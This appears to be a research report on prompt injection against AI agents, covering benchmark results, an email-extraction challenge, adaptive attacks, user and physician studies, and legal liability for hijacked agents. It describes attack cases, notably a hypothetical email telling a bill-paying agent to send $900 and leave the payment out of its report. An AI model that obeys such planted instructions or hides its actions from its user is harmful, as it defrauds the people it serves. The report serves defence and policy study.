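The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that Opus 5's result of zero vulnerable scenarios out of 129 also depends on auto mode. Even with auto mode, 129 scenarios are too few to show that the true rate is zero. If 2.3% of all similar scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The result applies only to attackers like those in the test.

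### Later results from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published less data that outsiders can compare than Anthropic has. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI's October figures for another model, GPT-6 Sol, were 99.99% resistance to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones.

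The score of 97.13% means that about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, almost 300 times the rate for direct attacks. Anthropic's score comes from a different test, so we can't compare the two to determine which company's model is safer.

According to VentureBeat, Google claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" in its late 2025 model card for Gemini 3, but reported only improvements over earlier models, not attack success rates. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 3's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, which sells security services and so benefits from finding weaknesses, says no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. This suggests that the model is unusually resistant but not immune.

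### Six thousand emails

The most encouraging evidence from outside the large developers comes from a public challenge run by the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval. He gave an assistant called Fiu a file of secrets and invited anyone to try to extract them by email. Fiu ran on the free agent OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, and a few lines of instructions told it never to reveal the file or run commands because of an email. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked.

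People claimed to be administrators, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages. Irarrázaval had expected prompt injection to be much easier, and was less worried about it afterward.

The challenge was harder for attackers than many real situations. Fiu could reply to emails but had instructions not to, because replies cost too much, so attackers usually couldn't learn from its responses. Irarrázaval thinks 20 emails in a conversation would be more dangerous than 20 separate attempts. Fiu also inferred after about 500 emails that it was probably part of a security exercise. At first it read emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. Irarrázaval then changed the setup so that it handled each email separately.

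The defence also had drawbacks. Processing the emails cost more than $500, and Google suspended Fiu's account for three days because of the unusual traffic. When someone sent a screenshot to congratulate Fiu on the challenge's popularity, Fiu replied that the praise might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. The suspicion was reasonable in this case, but ordinary customers would find it annoying.

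When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, however, attackers broke it in more than half of cases within 200 attempts, even with safeguards. The email senders, by contrast, were mostly guessing, and they had one target, which Fiu's instructions specifically protected. A model that a crowd of strangers finds very hard to fool by email can still be vulnerable to an attacker who can practise on a different kind of task.

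### Can prompt injection be solved?

Optimists point to the rapid fall in attack success rates. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and found this more exciting than the model's other test scores. Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and risk detection if they keep trying.

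Others doubt that any such improvement can become a general solution. Security expert Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention is "impossible in the general case", though developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

The claim that prompt injection cannot be prevented is less certain than the others. One of Schneier's readers objected that the paper Schneier cited was about jailbreaks and did not prove this claim. The reader accepted that current LLMs, which receive everything as one stream of text, might always confuse trusted and untrusted material, but thought a different kind of model might not. Nobody has yet shown that such a model would be as useful as current ones.

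The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that fixed tests miss adaptive attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Anthropic cites, Milad Nasr and others attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Heaton describes an AI product that scored zero in a commissioned test but that a researcher later defeated. Google also warned in 2025 that adaptive attacks make basic protections ineffective, according to The Hacker News (2025).

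The two sides agree on more than it seems, since attack success rates can fall without any guarantee of security. They differ mainly on whether low rates are enough to give agents more freedom. They probably are for an agent that manages a shopping list, but for one with access to a bank account, the results favour keeping the fixed limits that designs such as CaMeL provide, because those limits still hold when somebody finds a new way to mislead the model. Such designs can come close to a general solution for tasks with a predictable plan, but they restrict what the agent can do. This fits a view VentureBeat attributes to Schneier, that companies can optimise agents for speed, intelligence or security, but not all three.

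### What 1% means for millions of users

When Anthropic published the results for Opus 4.5, it wrote that a 1% attack success rate was still a "meaningful risk". The size of that risk depends on how often agents encounter attacks. Suppose 10 million people use an assistant that reads 100 web pages a day for each of them, and one page in a million contains an injection. The assistant would encounter 365,000 injections a year. At a 1% success rate, 3,650 of those would succeed, or about ten a day. Each user's chance of being a victim in a given year would be about 0.04%.

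Attackers can also target many people at once. At a 1% success rate, a fraudster who sent 10,000 bank customers €0.02 each, along with an injection, would mislead about 100 of the customers' assistants for €200, or €2 per assistant. Even if only one in 20 of those 100 customers then gave away a password, the fraudster would get five passwords for €40 each.

This calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but users of the same assistant share a model. A 1% average could mean that every attack works once in 100 attempts, or that one attack in 100 works almost every time. In the second case, an attacker can test attacks privately until one works, then use it on every user. The developer may notice the repeated attack and block it, but the first victims will already have lost their data or money.

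## What users and professionals notice, and when they should trust, 2024 to 2026

When an attack gets past a developer's defences, the last protection is the person who reads the answer or approves the action. How much that person checks depends on trust, meaning their willingness to rely on the system. Trust does not always match trustworthiness, meaning how far the system deserves that reliance, so high trust is not evidence of security.

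Trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with a system's actual reliability. If an assistant gets 99% of routine prescriptions right and 70% of complicated ones, a doctor with calibrated trust would check most of the complicated ones and only a few of the routine ones. That works because the doctor can tell which prescriptions are complicated, but a hidden attack gives no sign of which prescriptions it has affected.

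### Why the usual cues fail

People often judge advice by how fluent and confident it sounds and by the explanations that come with it. A model working from a false premise still writes fluently and gives plausible explanations. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of explanations on 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI that was right in 73% of cases. Adding explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. When the AI gave explanations, the students treated it as 15.2 points more accurate than it was.

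On average the explanations helped by about 3.3 points. If their benefit when the AI is right and their harm when it is wrong stayed the same, explanations would do more harm than good only if the AI were wrong more than 56% of the time. That is unlikely in ordinary use, but an attacker can make the AI wrong every time for a chosen patient. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a smaller trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain.

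Patients have even less basis for judging AI answers. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study whose participants couldn't tell doctors' answers from AI answers, and rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'.

### The physician experiment

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether expertise helps. The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all working in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases from that field, with help from an AI model.

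Each physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing it. In one, the model had instructions to steer the physician towards correct choices, and in the other, towards harmful ones. Experts had agreed which choices were correct and which were harmful. The results cover 2,485 decisions that the model tried to influence, about 11 per physician.

| Result | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
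|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it and 49 did report something. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

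Because every physician worked in both conditions, the difference can't be due to one group being less skilled or careful. But the comparison is with physicians using a helpful AI, not physicians working alone, so some of the gap reflects good advice preventing mistakes, not just bad advice causing them.

### From the experiment to the clinic

The experiment shows what can happen once an attacker controls a medical assistant, but it doesn't measure how often attackers gain that control. In a real clinic, an attacker would first have to get harmful instructions to the model, and the model would have to follow them throughout the conversation. If that happened in 2% of attempts and doctors then acted on half of the bad advice, about 1% of attempts would lead to a harmful decision. In this example, the doctors' review halves the risk, which is useful but far less protection than most people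 would expect from a specialist.

*Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026) notes that its cases were simulated. A doctor in a hospital can examine the patient, and a nurse or pharmacist may question an order. Doctors may also take more care when someone could get hurt, but they are often tired and short of time. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters most.

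Other studies support the general finding but disagree about experience. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
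|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in this study, though the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. A conversational model can answer an expert's doubts, which a one-line suggestion can't. This may be why experience made no clear difference in Barrit and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The ten correct suggestions are also relevant to real attacks, because a hijacked assistant benefits from the trust it earned while it was working properly.

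Evidence that contradicts the AI doesn't always help either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes two experiments in which physicians decided whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The physicians could see from the results that the classification made no difference, but they continued to follow it. They also failed to notice that the treatment in the second experiment didn't work at all.

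Doctors may underestimate this problem. One trainee interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of German general practice, said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, offers some support for that statement. Researchers couldn't tell from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted the consultation, and they took this as strong evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting its assessments. But the chatbot was designed to help, and if its suggestions matched what the physicians would have done anyway, following them wouldn't show in the notes.

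### Do ordinary users notice a hijacked agent?

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people each do three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or writing a medical report. The participants used agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, mostly through indirect prompt injection. The researchers asked them afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and also compared three kinds of warning.

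| Warning | Noticed something or were unsure |
|---|---|
| One general notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task after suspicious output | 25.0% |

With only the general notice, 2.7% of participants correctly described the attack, compared with 17.2% with the interrupting alert. Both figures are low, given that almost nine in ten participants had a degree and about three quarters had said they felt confident of spotting problems with AI. Confidence made no measurable difference to what people noticed. Participants considered the medical task the most serious but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

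The paper suggests that technical experts are more vulnerable than others because they detected 6.8% of attacks with the general notice, compared with 9.6% for everyone else, but that gap could easily be chance. The paper also gives two different sets of sizes for the three warning groups, so the comparison between warnings is less certain. Because every agent was compromised, the results don't show how many people would have found something odd about an uncompromised one.

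Alerts helped most when the answer was easy to check. With alerts, the share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings. But many people who saw an alert and still missed the attack said they trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the alert as a sign that the system was well protected.

It is less clear how many people know what prompt injection is. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *STUDY* (2025), a September survey of more than 6,500 people in seven countries, found that 65% used AI and that most users had no training in its risks. People who run their own agents tend to think about risk in terms of access. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), users of OpenClaw mostly worried about which files, passwords and networks the agent could reach, and they decided what to allow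 when they installed it. This approach is sensible even for someone who has never heard of prompt injection.

### Approving without reading

Many AI agents ask for permission before a risky action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software professionals about these requests. Of the 107 who answered this part, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

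Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of the agent's requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

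The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, which fits the idea that people stop reading when they see too many requests.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether letting people set rules in advance protects them better. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

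| Method | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model handles some actions and passes on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Perhaps setting rules made them feel the system was already protecting them, though the study didn't test this. People felt equally in control with all three methods.

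The study involved no attacker, and some of the agent's actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, were arguably helpful. It therefore measures how willing people are to let an agent go beyond its task, and an injection would also depend on that willingness.

Users cannot judge some approval requests even when they read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had blanket approval, and in 31, the request didn't make the effect clear.

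### Worried people keep using AI

In April 2026 the security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the US and UK. Its *AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 83.9% of those who used chatbots at least weekly had two or more concerns about them, and that 35.5% of users rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident. Another security company titled its own survey *90% of people don’t trust AI with their data*. Both companies sell protection and so may benefit from reporting distrust, but the larger problem is that stated concerns are weak evidence of how much people rely on AI. According to CMOtech UK, a 2026 survey by the consultancy Prophet found that 13% of people who used AI for personal reasons shared medical information with it to get health advice. The bank customers who gave agents their passwords also trusted them a great deal.

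*Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*, published by Which?, reports that in May 2026, 71% of UK adults worried about how businesses collect and use their data, up from 60% in August 2023. Each survey round covered about 2,000 people. The question wasn't specific to AI, and the results don't show whether any particular leak caused the rise.

There is little evidence on whether news of a breach changes what people do. Exploding Topics' *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public* describes a poll in which 28.35% of people who had just learned about privacy risks said they intended to use AI less. Such intentions often fade. Usage records from before and after a leak, such as ChatGPT's in March 2023, would be much better evidence.

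### Relying too much or too little

Refusing a useful system is also a mistake. Let *b* be the benefit of giving an assistant a task, *h* the loss if an attack succeeds and *q* the chance that one does. Using the assistant is worthwhile on average if (1 − *q*)*b* > *qh*, or

*q* < *b* / (*b* + *h*).

If an assistant saves its owner €2 of time on each bill, but a successful attack would cost €2,000, the assistant is worth using only if attacks succeed on fewer than one bill in 1,001. If the bank limits the loss to €100, the threshold rises to one bill in 51. The assistant is then worth using at an attack success rate about 20 times higher, although the limit does not make attacks any less likely to succeed.

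In medicine, the benefit of following AI advice can be large, since doing nothing was riskier in the NOHARM cases than following any of the systems tested. A doctor who ignored all AI advice for fear of manipulation might harm more patients than an attacker would. But doctors may also have a personal reason to rely on AI too much. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that they are more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they overrule it.

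In F-Secure's survey, 51.4% of people who didn't use chatbots said that even a strong security guarantee wouldn't change their minds. That may be reasonable if they have other objections or no need for a chatbot, but it suggests that better security alone won't persuade most non-users to start using one.

### Which signals could help?

Published test results are the most obvious signal, but attack success rates depend so much on the task and the number of attempts that few patients or bank customers could interpret them. A hospital's security staff could interpret them, especially if they asked for results on tasks like their own. None of the studies above tested whether seeing such results improves anyone's decisions.

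Incident records have a different weakness, because people can't report attacks they don't notice. Of the 190 misled doctors, 49 (26%) found something unusual, though almost none of them identified the cause. The rest would have had nothing to report. If ten misled doctors each had an independent 26% chance of reporting a vague doubt, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%. A hospital that collected such doubts might detect an attack that no single doctor understood. It would also receive many false alarms, and busy doctors would probably report less than study participants.

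Visible limits on an agent's powers have the best support. People understand them fairly well, and 98.1% of the professionals whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Limits enforced by ordinary software also work when nobody is paying attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox, a closed-off area in which an agent can act freely, reduced permission requests by 84%. Users might pay more attention to the remaining requests, but a sandbox protects the user only if it is set up correctly.

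Asking users to approve whole plans instead of single steps may also help. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed but only 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected many plans for being poor rather than unsafe, but they were at least reading them. A plan wouldn't reveal an injection that the agent encountered later, so the software would still have to keep the agent to what the user approved.

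## Who is responsible when an insecure system does harm, 2024 to 2026

Users rarely notice an attack on an AI system, so a person who lost money or received bad medical treatment may ask the companies behind the system for a remedy. Those companies can blame one another, the attacker, or the user.

### A $900 payment

Suppose Dana, who banks in the US, has given her bank password to an agent that pays her bills. A small company sells the agent, which runs on another company's LLM. A stranger emails Dana what looks like a plumber's invoice. The email contains hidden instructions to send $900 to the stranger's account and leave the payment out of the agent's report, and the agent follows them.

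| Party | Knew | Controlled | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | That the invoice was a trick | The email and the receiving account | $900 |
| Developer of the LLM | That some injections succeed, and how often in its own tests | The model's training and filters | A fee for each use |
| Deployer, which sells the agent | That injections exist, and what the agent could do in a bank account | The agent's permissions, payment limits and requests for confirmation | A subscription |
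| Dana | That software makes mistakes, but probably not that an email could give it orders | Whether to use the agent and share the password | A few minutes per bill |
| Bank | That some customers share passwords, but not what Dana had asked for | Logins and checks on payments | Very little |

The attacker is the only one who meant harm and deserves most of the blame. But victims often can't find the attacker, so the others have to settle who should have prevented the theft and who should pay for it.

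The deployer controlled the most useful precaution. Suppose a million people use the agent and attackers steal $900 from 1,000 of them each year. Asking users to confirm every new recipient would take 50 cents' worth of each user's time a year and prevent 800 of the thefts, or $720,000 of losses. Under the negligence test that US judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than *PL*, the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Here *B* is $0.50 per user and the precaution reduces *PL* by $0.72. But if users bear all the losses, the deployer saves nothing by adding the confirmation step, and may lose customers who find it annoying.

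### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that society must either give up learning machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. He reasoned that people are normally responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, so a failure is the fault of either the maker or an operator who misused it. But a learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote, and its maker can't predict each action.

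The developer of Dana's LLM could argue that it never wrote a rule telling the model to pay strangers, and that it couldn't have known this particular email would work.

The main objection is that responsibility doesn't require control over each action. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict which visitor it will bite, but is still responsible for leaving the gate open. Developers publish the rates at which prompt injections succeed against their own models, so they can foresee this kind of failure, if not each case. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with such machines.

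The objection is convincing for known weaknesses, but Matthias's argument is stronger for unknown ones. A company that used an image classifier in 2012, before researchers had described adversarial examples, could honestly say it had no reason to expect them.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, lost control of the plane. Much of the blame went to the pilots rather than to a system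 that had left them unprepared.

Suppose an AI agent asks a user to approve payment of a fraudulent $900 invoice, and she does. The deployer could then say the payment was her decision, although nothing in the request would have revealed the fraud. A doctor who signs a treatment plan written by a hijacked AI assistant would be in a similar position.

But the nearest human is sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety practices. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors did not charge the company. The case could be an example of a moral crumple zone or of an operator who failed to do her job. Excusing every operator would give operators less reason to pay attention.

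Elish's idea therefore can't settle a case until someone establishes how much control the person really had. For an approval request, that control depends on what the request showed and how many others the person had to handle. If the request Dana approved had included a warning that the account number came from an email and didn't match the plumber's usual account, she would share some of the blame.

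### Selling a product with a known weakness

Developers can't yet prevent every prompt injection, so anyone who sells an AI agent is selling a product with a known flaw. That can be acceptable, since people also sell cars knowing that some will crash, but it gives the seller obligations to the people who bear the risk.

One option is to get users' informed consent. A user whose AI agent reads their email would need to know that a stranger's message can redirect the agent, what the agent could then do, and who would pay for the loss. A general warning that AI makes mistakes includes none of this information. Consent also applies only to the person who gives it. A patient may not know that their doctor uses an AI assistant, and people who email the user haven't agreed to let the agent read their messages.

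A user's consent doesn't relieve the seller of responsibility if the seller could cheaply reduce the risk. A $100 limit on payments to new recipients would have cut Dana's loss by $800. Such limits are most inconvenient for people who depend on the agent because they find online banking difficult, which is a reason to let users raise the limit after a clear warning.

Compensation can cover the losses that remain. In the example, repaying all 1,000 victims would cost $900,000 a year, or 90 cents per user. That would add little to a subscription, whereas losing $900 could seriously hurt a household. Having to repay victims would also give the deployer a financial reason to prevent thefts. The usual objection is that people who expect a refund become careless or make false claims. Having victims pay the first $50 would reduce that problem but not remove it.

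### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said customers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. It also linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within the 90 days and did not get the reduced fare.

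In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

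The chatbot gave an honest customer a wrong answer without anyone having attacked it, so this wasn't a security case. The tribunal didn't state in its decision whether the chatbot used an LLM. If a stranger had planted the false policy in a document the chatbot read, the tribunal would have had to decide what reasonable care against such attacks involves. If the customer had tricked the chatbot, the claim would probably have failed for lack of reasonable reliance. In December 2023, a user got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a car for $1. Someone who engineers such an offer can hardly claim to have been misled by it.

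Business Law Today acknowledges that the tribunal's ruling is not a court decision but calls it a reminder that companies remain liable for the actions of their AI tools. That goes somewhat further than the ruling, which concerned a statement, not an action such as a payment. The law firm Foley & Lardner is more cautious about security, saying it is unclear whether failing to test a product for prompt injection would count as negligence, fall under product liability or require a new law.

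### Medical devices in the US

The US has specific security rules for medical devices. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that attackers could exploit. A manufacturer that wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear or approve such a device has to:

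- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a process for handling reports from outsiders
- show reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and provide updates
- list the software components in the device, including those from other suppliers.

The FDA explains the evidence it expects in guidance finalised in June 2025 and updated in February 2026. In a separate draft on AI-enabled devices, from January 2025, it asks manufacturers to consider threats such as data poisoning, evasion, model theft and leaks of training data. Guidance isn't legally binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it has to satisfy the FDA in some other way.

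These rules cover only products that the law treats as devices. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that gives doctors recommendations, as long as they can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The exclusion makes sense if doctors catch bad advice, but most of the physicians in Barrit and colleagues' experiment made at least one harmful decision with a misleading AI. The exclusion could therefore leave doctors in Elish's moral crumple zone, responsible for checking advice from software that the FDA hasn't checked.

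### Legal questions about Utah's pilot

Utah's prescription pilot raises the question of who has the authority to approve such a system, since a state can waive its own laws but not federal law. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) explains that Utah waived its laws on unprofessional conduct for Doctronic, as it can for companies in its test programme.

Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Ravi Parikh, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen. They ask whether the pilot's AI system needs FDA review as a medical device before use, and whether it could violate federal misbranding laws, which require prescriptions to come from a licensed practitioner. The FDA's apparent decision not to intervene doesn't answer either question, and a later administration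 could take a different view.

If the FDA treated the renewal system as a cyber device, Doctronic would have to include a plan for handling vulnerability reports in its application. Such a plan seems useful, since Doctronic twice closed Mindgard's report on its public chatbot.

According to The Next Web, the pilot's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. This provides a form of compensation, but an injured patient might still find it hard to prove that an attack, or even an error, had occurred.

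Doctronic also told regulators that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is evidence about ordinary accuracy, not resistance to manipulation, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

### Who pays when an agent sends the money?

US consumers have strong protection against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains the limits in Regulation E, the main federal rule. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50. The limit is $500 for a later report made within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the transfer. After that, the customer may be liable for the full amount of any further transfers.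 If no card or password was lost or stolen, a customer who reports the transfer within the 60 days owes nothing. Banks can't raise these limits by contract or because the customer was careless.

Dana's case depends on whether the $900 transfer was unauthorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's version of the rule, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody other than the customer starts without actual authority and that brings the customer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card or password, unless the customer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, the customer is "fully liable" if, for example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the customer gave them.

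A bank would compare the agent to the co-worker. It would argue that Dana must bear the $900 loss because she gave the agent her password, even though the agent did more than she wanted. Her lawyer would reply that the stranger started the transfer, and that she gave the stranger nothing. The commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the card or password from the customer by fraud. On that reading, Dana would owe nothing, or at most $50, if she reported the theft promptly.

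The rule's wording causes difficulties for both sides. It defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so an agent isn't one. The bank could still argue that Dana gave her password to the company that sells the agent. The exception for fraud doesn't clearly apply, because the stranger never obtained the password and only got the agent to use it.

Lawyers and banks disagree about how much is settled. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from a US law firm, calls the question of who is responsible, the customer or the bank, "largely settled". In its view, customers who share their login details with a person or an AI bear the consequences, unless they had told the bank that the permission had ended or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats as open whether this exclusion covers AI agents,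 and asks specifically about an agent that an attacker has compromised. Goodwin's view is persuasive when an agent misunderstands its owner, but the alert doesn't discuss compromised agents.

The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks could bear some of the losses, because Regulation E also makes them correct "errors", which include incorrect transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that in a dispute the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer, but it may have no record of what the customer told the agent.

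For credit cards, however, Goodwin says a purchase counts as authorised if the buyer had even apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. Cardholders can still dispute goods that didn't arrive as agreed, and in practice the shop then bears the loss. Dana could also claim against the company that sold her the agent, though Goodwin says the outcome would depend on the facts, including what the user said and what records exist. Visa now requires companies that provide agent payments to verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that reflect them and keep records, which would make such claims easier to judge.

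### Banks rewrite their terms

Some banks have tried to settle who is responsible through their contracts. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), citing *Wired*, reports that new terms at Wells Fargo from 24 November treat a transaction by a customer's AI agent as the customer's own. Customers are liable even if the agent misunderstands them or exceeds its permissions, unless consumer protection law provides otherwise. Under the terms, the bank also has no duty to check whether an agent's instructions are valid. Citibank has made a similar change.

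Banks can't contract out of Regulation E, so these terms would not make Dana liable if the transfer is legally unauthorised. They could still discourage customers from claiming money they are owed.

The Korea Daily also quotes PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, who wants AI developers to share responsibility for such losses. He has an interest in saying so, but the table above gives some support for his view. The companies behind the agent knew more about its weaknesses, and had more control over them, than Dana or the bank did.

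Regulators have been slow to say how the rules apply. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that federal regulators and most states had issued no specific guidance on agent payments and had not indicated that they soon would. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

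PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining how banks assign liability for AI agents. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking into whether major banks' new terms unfairly shift losses from AI agents to customers.

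### European rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection isn't listed, but the general requirement is broad enough to include it. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

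Many medical AI systems count as high-risk under the Act, as does software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act explicitly excludes software for detecting financial fraud from the credit category. Its list of high-risk systems does not mention agents that pay bills, so Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to an agent like Dana's.

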